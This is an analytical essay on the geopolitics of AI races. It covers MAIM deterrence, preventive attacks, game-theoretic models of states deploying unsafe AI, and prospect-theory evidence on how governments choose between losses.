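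Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself, while MAIM has no comparable event that marks when a state should act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

The trailing state may be unable to destroy the leading project. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Sabotage is easier, but Mueller notes that operations small enough to conceal may achieve less. They could still be attractive, because an attempt with almost no downside is worth making even with a minimal chance of success.

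Such operations are difficult to deter. The victim may not know who was responsible, and a threat to answer minor sabotage with a major war is hard to believe. Damaging the attacker's own AI industry in return would not be much of a punishment either. Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook for the opponent's queen, a trade that a state losing the race might gladly make.

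RAND critics of MAIM favour measures that would make attacks fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr proposes dispersing and hardening data centres and making formal commitments not to attack a rival's AI projects.

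These measures conflict with MAIM, which depends on the leading project remaining vulnerable. If hardening works, the trailing state has less reason to attack, but the leading state also has less reason to hold back. Hardening that only partly works may not prevent an attack. In the example, when the loss from war is 0.1, hardening prevents an attack only if it cuts the chance of success today from 0.6 to 0.29 or less.

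### Which state has more reason to strike

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which the approach of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for a war to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

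The commitment problem can produce this pattern because a state that is ahead can still be declining relative to its rivals. A state that alone possesses AGI may expect its monopoly to end, and its new capabilities may make an attack more likely to succeed, with fewer losses. A trailing state has neither advantage and would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist.

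In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables that the RAND analysis uses (Clark, 2025). They are the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military benefits and a rapid, lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. Even then, a state will attack only if it believes that force can stop its rival without starting a general war.

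Clark concludes that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that they have to strike.

### How to tell a preventive attack from a gamble

A preventive attack can look just like gambling for resurrection. In the worked example, a state with a 30 percent chance of victory would attack. An observer who saw only those odds might conclude that its leader was trying to save himself. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the government expected from peace as well as from war.

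Assessments that officials wrote before the decision are especially useful. If decline was the motive, the officials should have compared fighting now with the terms the state could expect later, and concluded that fighting was better for the country on average. If they concluded that peace was better and the leader attacked anyway, the national interest as they saw it cannot explain his choice.

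The choice of military plan is also evidence of why a state attacks. A government trying to prevent decline should choose the plan with the best average result for the country, while a leader gambling to stay in office should choose the plan most likely to keep him there.

The expected damage from a war also affects the two motives differently. In the example, a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation stops the declining state from attacking. It might not stop a leader who would lose office if he kept the peace, because he still has a 60 percent chance of winning. An attack despite that risk would therefore suggest a gamble, unless the government sincerely expected to keep the war limited.

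Timing can help distinguish preventive attacks from gambles for resurrection when documents are missing. Preventive attacks should come shortly before an expected shift in power, such as the completion of a rival's reactor, whatever is happening in domestic politics. Gambles for resurrection should follow defeats or other events that threaten the leader's hold on power. Historians can check this for past attacks on nuclear programmes, because they can often date both the rival's progress and the attacking leader's troubles.

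Leaders' public explanations are weaker evidence. A leader who fears removal has a motive to describe his attack as necessary to prevent national decline, and officials may adjust their forecasts to suit him. Estimates written before his position came under threat deserve more weight. Mueller cites Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation, but that description alone does not show whether Japan's leaders were desperate about the country's future or their own.

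## Models of races to deploy a dangerous technology

A trailing state can gamble without attacking its rival, by deploying its own system before learning how to control it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states would do this. The paper is a draft marked preliminary, so its results are provisional.

### Waiting, cautious deployment and full deployment

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

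In every period, both states simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully, using the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 2 can also deploy cautiously, using a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk of failure or disaster.

Below level 3, full deployment is more likely to cause a shared disaster than cautious deployment. A state is also more likely to win if it deploys a more powerful version. An attempt may simply fail, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, or the order is random if the versions are equally powerful.

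The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, where e is enmity. If either state causes a disaster, both receive −1. Stafford and colleagues assume that e lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

The model's equilibria are pairs of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing its own. Where several exist, the reported results use the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so they describe a best case. At some intermediate levels of risk, each state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, and a more reckless equilibrium is also possible.

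In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. Cautious deployment carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table shows how behaviour changes with the risk of full deployment when one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The overall chances of disaster in the last column follow from the example's figures.

| Risk of disaster from full deployment | Leading state | Trailing state | Both states, if the trailing one catches up | Overall chance of disaster |
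|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys cautiously | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy cautiously | 4% |

The trailing state starts to wait when the risk reaches about 17 percent, and the leading state does so at about 20 percent. With enmity of 0.6, the states start to wait only at higher risks.

The table also shows how safety research can backfire. Cutting the risk of full deployment from 18 to 16 percent nearly doubles the overall chance of disaster, because both states then consider the powerful version safe enough to use. Further cuts reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying fully and cannot become more reckless.

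### When a trailing state cuts corners

Stafford and colleagues find that a trailing state cuts corners only if its enmity is high, meaning it strongly minds losing to its rival, and its existing technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. If either condition is missing, it waits, however strongly the other is met.

A trailing state that meets both conditions may become less dangerous by catching up. At level 1, it has to use the best version it has, with all the risk of full deployment, whereas at level 2 it can use an equally powerful version cautiously. When enmity is low or the trailing state's technology is weak, catching up makes the state more dangerous, because it starts to deploy instead of waiting.

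The leading state may also take more risk when the trailing state is desperate. It can deploy a more powerful version of the technology to win before the trailing state causes a disaster.

Changes in most of the model's parameters can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on the values of the others, but higher enmity never lowers it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

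In theory, outside powers could reduce the danger by helping a desperate trailing state catch up or by helping the leading state pull so far ahead that its rival gives up. The paper warns against treating this as general advice, because reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying may work better.

### A one-step version

The full model has too many moving parts to work through by hand. A simplification with only one decision, which does not appear in the paper, shows the main trade-off. Suppose that waiting means certain defeat, which costs the trailing state e. Deploying causes a shared disaster with probability d and brings victory with probability w. Otherwise the attempt fails and the rival wins anyway. The expected cost of deploying is

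d + (1 − d − w)e

This is less than e, the cost of waiting, when

e > d/(d + w)

The right-hand side is the chance that the deployment ends in disaster, given that it ends in either disaster or victory. Harmless failures do not matter, because they leave the state where it would have been if it had waited.

If d is 0.2 and w is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so a state that considers its rival's victory half as bad as a disaster would deploy. If the state is further behind and w is only 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.2/0.25, or 0.8, and the same state would wait because it has too little to gain from accepting the same risk of disaster.

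The threshold also rises if a state that waits might still be first to master the technology safely. Suppose the two states are level and each has an even chance of being first. A state then loses e/2 on average by waiting, and deploys only if e is greater than 2d/(d + w). With d at 0.2 and w at 0.3, the threshold doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Stafford and colleagues derive the same condition for whether level states will start deploying before they have mastered the technology.

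Some governments might judge defeat to be worse than a shared disaster, perhaps because they expect the winner to destroy their state. For them, e is greater than 1. Since d/(d + w) can never be greater than 1, they would deploy at any odds, even with no chance of winning. A disaster would at least prevent their rival's victory. The full model excludes such governments by assuming that e is below 1.

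The leading state may also cause the disaster. If it does so with probability r when the trailing state waits, the trailing state's expected loss from waiting is r + (1 − r)e instead of e. Suppose a victory for the trailing state would stop the leading state's project and so remove this danger. The table shows the minimum enmity at which the trailing state would then deploy, with d still at 0.2.

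| Chance that the leading state causes a disaster | Threshold if w = 0.3 | Threshold if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.67 |

In the bottom row, a trailing state with a good chance of winning would deploy even against a rival it hardly disliked, mainly to prevent the rival's accident. This holds only if winning stops the rival from deploying its own dangerous system. Otherwise, winning does not remove the risk of that accident, and the threshold stays at d/(d + w).

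The danger from the leading state also explains the 17 percent figure in the full model. In that example, full deployment by the trailing state ends in victory or disaster half the time, so d + w is 0.5. With enmity of 0.3, the one-step formula implies that the trailing state will wait once d is above 15 percent. In the full model, the leading state's cautious deployment might also cause a disaster, which raises the expected loss from waiting from 0.30 to about 0.35 and the threshold for d to about 17 percent.

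These calculations treat the state as a single actor, but a head of government who would lose office if the rival won might act as though enmity were much higher than it is for the country. The calculations also leave out the option of attacking the leading state, which a government might prefer if it had little chance of winning the race.

### Why a larger disaster might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a bleaker conclusion. The paper first appeared in 2025, and Tan revised it in May 2026. It considers two equally capable states, each of which can deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the states share a prize worth V. The second state's share is S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

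First state: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose the first state to deploy a system wins a prize worth 50 if the system is safe, and the second state wins nothing. Deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 200 in a disaster. The first state's expected payoff is 40 − 40 − 10, or −10, and the second's is −40. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If each would lose 400 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs fall to −50 and −80, and going first is still better by 30.

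Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It covers every prize large enough to make going first better than going second, but too small to make deployment worthwhile in itself. The region runs from 12.5 to 62.5 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and extends to 112.5 if the loss would be 400. A larger disaster doesn't change the states' behaviour, but makes it jointly irrational over a wider range of prizes.

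A larger potential disaster can even speed up the race if each state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, though they cannot both be right. In the example, suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. By its estimate, going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. This makes going first worth an extra 20 if the disaster would cause a loss of 200, and an extra 40 if the loss would be 400.

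Tan also doubts that a serious but limited AI accident would slow the race. Such an accident might convince governments that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but that belief would not change their decision unless it led them to change the payoffs, for example through a treaty.

### What each model assumes about waiting

The two models differ on whether fear of disaster restrains states. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a high enough risk makes both states hold back. The size of the disaster matters too, because enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to the disaster. If the disaster becomes twice as bad and the rival's victory stays as bad as before, enmity halves. A state with a threshold of 0.4 whose enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.3 would switch from deploying to waiting. In Tan's model, making the disaster twice as bad would have no effect.

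Tan disagrees with Stafford and colleagues because they model waiting differently. In Tan's model, if a state waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so the state faces the same risk of disaster and gives up the prize. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, waiting may reduce the risk because the state can learn to use the technology more safely, and its rival may also wait or deploy a safer version.

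A variant of the one-step calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that any deployment ends the race at once, and that the state's own system has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster and an 80 percent chance of bringing victory. If the rival's system is completely safe, the state deploys only when its enmity is above 0.2. If the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, the threshold falls to about 0.11. If the two systems are equally dangerous, which is the case Tan describes, the threshold is zero, even if each has a 90 percent chance of causing disaster.

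Tan recognises that fear of disaster can deter a state when waiting is safe, and gives a nuclear standoff as an example. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm of nuclear war counts only against striking. In the example with a prize of 50 and a loss of 200 from disaster, a state that could keep the peace by waiting would not deploy, because it would get 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying.

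Tan's assumption fits two states that are both about to deploy and have no way to stop each other. It fits a trailing state less well, because its system will often be more dangerous than its rival's and less likely to win. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state eventually masters the technology, which makes waiting look attractive, but they report broadly similar results in an extension where even the highest level of knowledge remains risky.

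A trailing state's choice therefore depends heavily on how careful it believes the leading state to be. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the United States and China are already in the suicide region, because each knows that the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. The model shows how governments with those beliefs would act, but it cannot establish whether these two governments hold them.

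### When restraint is stable

A simpler game from RAND makes the clash easier to understand. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical states that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either state accelerates, the added danger reduces both states' payoffs by c. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance of being first falls to x, which is less than one half.

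When both states hold back, neither gains by accelerating as long as

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left-hand side is what a state gains by improving its chance of being first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, this gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Restraint is stable if the added danger means a loss of 2 for each state. If the loss is only 1, restraint is unstable and the states face a prisoner's dilemma.

Even when restraint is stable, states may not choose it. If one state expects the other to accelerate, it will bear c whatever it does. As in Tan's model, c then cancels out, and accelerating is better by 1.6. A large enough disaster can therefore deter states that trust each other to hold back, but not states that expect a race. Tan similarly says that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, while his own model describes a race already under way.

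Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round and states receive smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. When c is 1, restraint fails in the single-round game. In the longer game with the same c, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as normal development yields at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 0.6. Restraint may therefore become harder to maintain as AGI approaches.

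Normal development may not earn more than acceleration before AGI arrives, since a state that accelerates might also have better products to sell. The states could still restrain each other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any violation. This can work if AGI is likely to be far off and both states earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by racing together. They must also be able to detect violations, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

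The RAND game has no trailing state because its two states are identical. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the extensions still to be studied.

### What happens when states learn the size of the gap

Verification may reveal how far apart the states are in the race, as well as whether they are keeping an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how knowing the size of this gap affects safety.

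In their model, each state has a randomly assigned level of research capability. Each state then chooses how much effort to put into safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its performance in the race falls linearly as that effort rises. The state that performs better is more likely to win. Only the winner uses the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its safety effort.

The effect of information depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. At the extreme, the better performer always wins. In that case, if both states know their capabilities, the leading state sets its safety effort equal to the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

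When enmity is 0.9, a state that leads by 0.9 or more can win without giving up any safety. If its lead is 0.45, it accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. If its lead is only 0.09, it accepts a 90 percent chance, because its rival could otherwise overtake it by giving up safety.

Learning the size of the gap therefore makes states more cautious when their capabilities are far apart and more reckless when they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Making both capabilities public lowers the overall risk when decisiveness is low and can raise it when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the effect reverses when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning.

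They expect races to become more decisive as the remaining technical steps become clearer. If so, openness may help early in a race but do harm near the end. Tan expects verification to follow a similar pattern. It reassures states while neither is close to AGI, but a trailing state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that close races are dangerous when capabilities are known, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one in which a capable, hostile state trails. The findings differ partly because states have different choices in the two models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up gains a safer way to achieve the same performance, and it can wait to learn more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose once and can improve their performance only by giving up safety.

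The basic version of the later model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster, so a desperate state that neglects safety and loses does no harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety effort matter too, the overall risk rises, because each state bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness and puts less effort into safety. Their basic model may therefore understate the danger from a trailing state that tests or deploys an unsafe system before the race is over.

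### Sharing the prize

If states race because the loser gets nothing, one remedy is to promise the loser a share. Tan calculates how large the second state's share would have to be for states to deploy only when their combined expected benefit was positive:

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

With an 80 percent chance of safety, a deployment cost of 10 and a disaster in which each state would lose 200, the share is 40/90, or about 44 percent. If each state would lose 400, the share rises to 47 percent. An equal split would remove any advantage of being first.

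Tan suggests a treaty based on a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute exceptional profits from AI. Such a treaty could divide income more easily than military power. It also faces the commitment problem, because a state with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. A promise to share is more credible if both states receive their shares as the technology develops, or if the loser keeps enough power to enforce the agreement.

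Even an imperfect promise could help by lowering enmity. In the one-step example with a threshold of 0.4, a trailing state with enmity of 0.5 deploys. It would wait if it expected to keep enough trade, security and political independence after losing that its enmity fell to 0.35.

### Liability for unsafe deployment

Tan also proposes a penalty that only the state that deploys first would pay, so the cost does not cancel out. A state would deposit money with an independent body beforehand and lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate.

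Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice what each state would lose in the disaster, or 400 in the example, because a state deciding for itself ignores the harm to its rival. Tan accepts that no state or company could deposit that much against global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. A deposit of 100 would raise the prize needed to trigger a race from 12.5 to 37.5.

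The calculation may overstate the deposit needed. Tan's formula applies the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance in this example. But under the rule he describes, a state would lose its deposit whenever it deployed without a certificate, even if no disaster followed. If the penalty were certain, a deposit of 80 would be enough.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A national regulator could demand deposits from companies, but no authority can make a great power hand over money that it will lose by pursuing its own security. Tan notes that a state might also consider the lost deposit a reasonable price for dominance. Liability seems better suited to restraining domestic companies than governments that fear defeat.

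### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, proposes a bargain that does not depend on the winner's goodwill. The trailing state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leading state shares other discoveries in return.

Paying the trailing state to stay out of the race would not have the same effect as sharing knowledge with it. If the leading state paid in instalments, it could stop paying once its rival was too far behind to compete. The trailing state would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leading state paid everything at once, the trailing state could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the trailing state able to return to the race, which gives the leading state a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

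Whether both sides will accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. When early advances in AI bring little benefit, the leading state can persuade its rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. When early advances are valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the trailing state must be close enough to force the leading state to deal. Under some conditions, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

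Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this result, and that some critics believe civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

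An AI agreement would run a similar risk. The knowledge that keeps the trailing state's threat credible may also make it capable enough to gamble if the agreement collapses. In the one-step example, raising the trailing state's chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the threshold for deployment from 0.8 to 0.4. Stafford and colleagues point out that sharing safety research also has a drawback, because a small improvement can persuade states to use a system they had considered too dangerous. They suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, to give states a reason to choose it instead.

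## Experiments on how people and politicians choose between losses

In the models of technological races, a government treats a 10 percent chance of disaster as exactly 10 percent and picks the option with the smaller average loss. People in experiments often do neither. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered participants a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92 percent of the participants took it. When the choice was between gains of the same size, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000.

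The money was hypothetical and nobody had a political office to lose, so fear of losing office cannot explain why so many people took a losing bet.

### How prospect theory values a gamble

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain choices like these. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters. In their account, a person first frames the decision, which includes settling on a reference point, and then values each option.

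Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, multiplies the utility of each final outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory alters both parts of that calculation. It values gains and losses from the reference point instead of final outcomes:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so losing 200 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency of people to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

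The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For losses, the weight is

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

The formula for gains is the same, except that 0.61 replaces 0.69. People who follow these formulas give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. A 5 percent chance of a loss counts as 11 percent, a 50 percent chance as 45 percent, and a 90 percent chance as 77 percent.

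The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25. The students compared gambles with a series of certain amounts, and Tversky and Kahneman used their choices to work out the certain amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median student considered a 50 percent chance of losing $200 as bad as a certain loss of $89, which is less than the average loss of $100. But a 5 percent chance of losing $100 was as bad as a certain loss of $8, which is more than the average loss of $5.

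When the chance of loss was 50 percent or more, 87 percent of the students' valuations showed risk acceptance. When it was 10 percent or less, 80 percent showed risk aversion. The students showed the opposite pattern for gains, avoiding risk when a gain was likely and accepting it when a gain was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

### Three losses with the same average

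In prospect theory, whether people take risks when they face losses depends partly on probability, which the common summary of the theory leaves out. The options in this table have the same average but very different values under the 1992 parameters.

| Option | Average loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 100 | 100 | −129 |
| 50% chance of losing 200 | 100 | −108 |
| 5% chance of losing 2,000 | 100 | −201 |

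A loss of 200 has a value of −238, and multiplying this by its weight of 0.454 gives −108. A loss of 2,000 has a value of about −1,807, and multiplying this by 0.111 gives −201. A person who faces a certain loss of 100 should therefore accept the even chance of losing 200 and refuse the small chance of losing 2,000. If the average loss stays at 100 while the possible loss grows and becomes less likely, the preference switches when the chance of loss falls to about 25 percent.

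Loss aversion has no effect on these choices, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies all three values equally. The willingness to gamble comes from diminishing sensitivity and from the low weight on likely losses.

The parameters also imply a limit on how bad a gamble people will accept. Suppose people must choose between a certain loss of 100 and a gamble that ends in either a larger loss or no loss. The theory predicts that people with these parameters will reject any such gamble with an average loss above about 128, which is the average loss from a 70 percent chance of losing 183. The office-seeking leader in Goemans and Fey's model, by contrast, would risk total defeat for a one-in-390 chance of a tolerable result. If the laboratory figures are even roughly right for governments, the psychology of loss can explain why they take moderately bad gambles, but they must have another motive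 for taking extremely bad ones.

### What the theory predicts for a state trailing in AI

The same formulas apply to the earlier one-step choice between accepting certain defeat, at a cost equal to the trailing state's enmity, e, and deploying an unsafe system. Suppose deployment has a 30 percent chance of success and a chance d of shared disaster, and the rival wins otherwise. The disaster, as the worst outcome, receives the weight w(d), and the rival's victory receives w(0.7) − w(d), because the total chance of some loss is 70 percent. The state deploys when

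e^0.88 > w(d) / [1 − w(0.7) + w(d)]

The table compares the resulting threshold with the one for a government that simply minimises its average loss.

| Chance of shared disaster | Minimum enmity, judging by averages | Minimum enmity, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Prospect theory predicts that a government will be more cautious than the averages imply if it believes disaster is unlikely, as in the choice between losing 100 for certain and a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000. It predicts more recklessness when the government believes disaster is fairly likely. At a 10 percent chance of disaster, the effects almost exactly cancel. A higher chance of disaster still deters the government in both columns, but it deters less under prospect theory.

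The top row is the least secure. Tversky and Kahneman say that their weighting formula works well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, but that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A government that treated a 1 percent chance of disaster as zero would deploy even if it barely minded its rival's victory. The difference between 1 and 5 percent may therefore matter less than whether officials take the possibility of disaster seriously.

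The preference for gambling also depends heavily on whether defeat looks certain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will stumble, so that waiting carries a 90 percent chance of losing 100 instead of a certainty, and the alternative is a 45 percent chance of losing 200. Both options have an average loss of 90. Their values under prospect theory are −100 and −101, so the theory no longer predicts a clear preference for the gamble. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision-Making* (2019), a handbook chapter, likewise warns that the predicted effect of describing options as gains or losses depends on how probabilities are spread across the options, and that political scientists have paid too little attention to this.

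A state that is behind in a race seldom faces a certain loss, because research programmes can fail and leads can shrink. But its leader may think the loss is certain if advisers say the race is as good as lost.

### How well the findings replicate

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 choices in the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They converted the amounts into present-day local currencies and gave every participant every question. The samples included 259 people in mainland China and 243 in the United States.

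The results replicated for 94 percent of the questions. Kahneman and Tversky had also compared pairs of questions to show, for instance, that preferences reverse when gains become losses. Twelve of these 13 comparisons replicated in the pooled data. In individual countries, 77 percent of the measured effects were smaller than in 1979.

Ruggeri and colleagues found the weakest support for the reversal between gains and losses, the finding that matters most for gambling by losing states. It appeared in 73 percent of the tests across countries, while the other five effects they examined appeared consistently in all 19 countries. In the comparison that failed, participants split almost evenly between a 20 percent chance of losing 4,000 and a 25 percent chance of losing 3,000. The 1979 participants had shown no clear preference either. But the comparison between a certain loss of 3,000 and an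 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 replicated in every country. The evidence for risk acceptance is therefore good when one option is a certain loss, but poor when both options leave a good chance of losing nothing.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites two earlier meta-analyses that found lower figures. One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and found 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of brand choice and found between 1.49 and 1.73.

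This disagreement matters for a state that is content with its present position and is considering a gamble that could improve or worsen it. In the 1992 experiment, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202. A government with a similar attitude would pass up many favourable gambles until it began to see its present position as a loss. If all of a state's options are losses, the disagreement doesn't affect the prediction, because loss aversion cancels out.

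Small or imaginary stakes are a weakness of these experiments. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students at Beijing University could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they showed little risk aversion over likely gains, so their choices only partly matched the usual pattern. The bets also involved only gains. There is much less evidence about large losses, because researchers cannot readily take three months' income from participants.

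### Attitudes to risk or difficulty with the problem

The economist Ryan Oprea (2024) argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that much of the pattern has nothing to do with risk. He described each lottery as a set of boxes containing money, one of which would be opened at random. He also offered what he called a deterministic mirror, which used the same boxes but paid their average for certain. If 10 of the 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror is worth exactly $2.50, and the only difficulty is calculating that value.

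Oprea's participants misjudged the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They behaved as if they overweighted small probabilities, even though the mirrors had no probabilities. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also tended to make larger errors with the lotteries. Oprea concluded that complexity, more than actual preferences about risk, produces the classic results.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data in a comment on the paper. Most participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Those who had made none valued the mirrors close to their true worth, but still showed the pattern that prospect theory predicts when they valued the lotteries. Some of the others may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries.

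The objection weakens Oprea's conclusion but does not rule out his idea, because participants who pass every check are probably better at arithmetic than those who fail, and may find both tasks easier. The dispute matters in practice because an error caused by difficulty should shrink when analysts do the sums properly, while a real attitude to loss should remain. A government has analysts, but its problem is much harder than any laboratory lottery, since nobody can tell it the probability that an untested AI system will escape control. If difficulty makes people respond too weakly to probabilities, it could distort the government's decision more than it distorts a choice about boxes.

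### Politicians and the way a choice is described

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of framing, published in 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. These options have the same outcomes as the first pair, but 78 percent of this group preferred the gamble.

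To test whether politicians resist such effects, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018, *Nonrepresentative Representatives*) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The framing of the options strongly affected the politicians' choices about risk. The politicians were also more inclined than citizens to continue with a failing policy after spending money on it, and to stay with whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one.

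The last two findings may affect a trailing state differently before and after it starts to gamble. Before a government has begun a reckless AI programme, restraint is the existing policy, and attachment to it should discourage the gamble. Once the programme has consumed a large budget, both tendencies favour carrying on. Downs and Rocke's leader gambles to stay in office, but the politicians in this experiment stuck with failing policies when no real office was at stake. Habits from a career of defending past decisions may still have influenced them.

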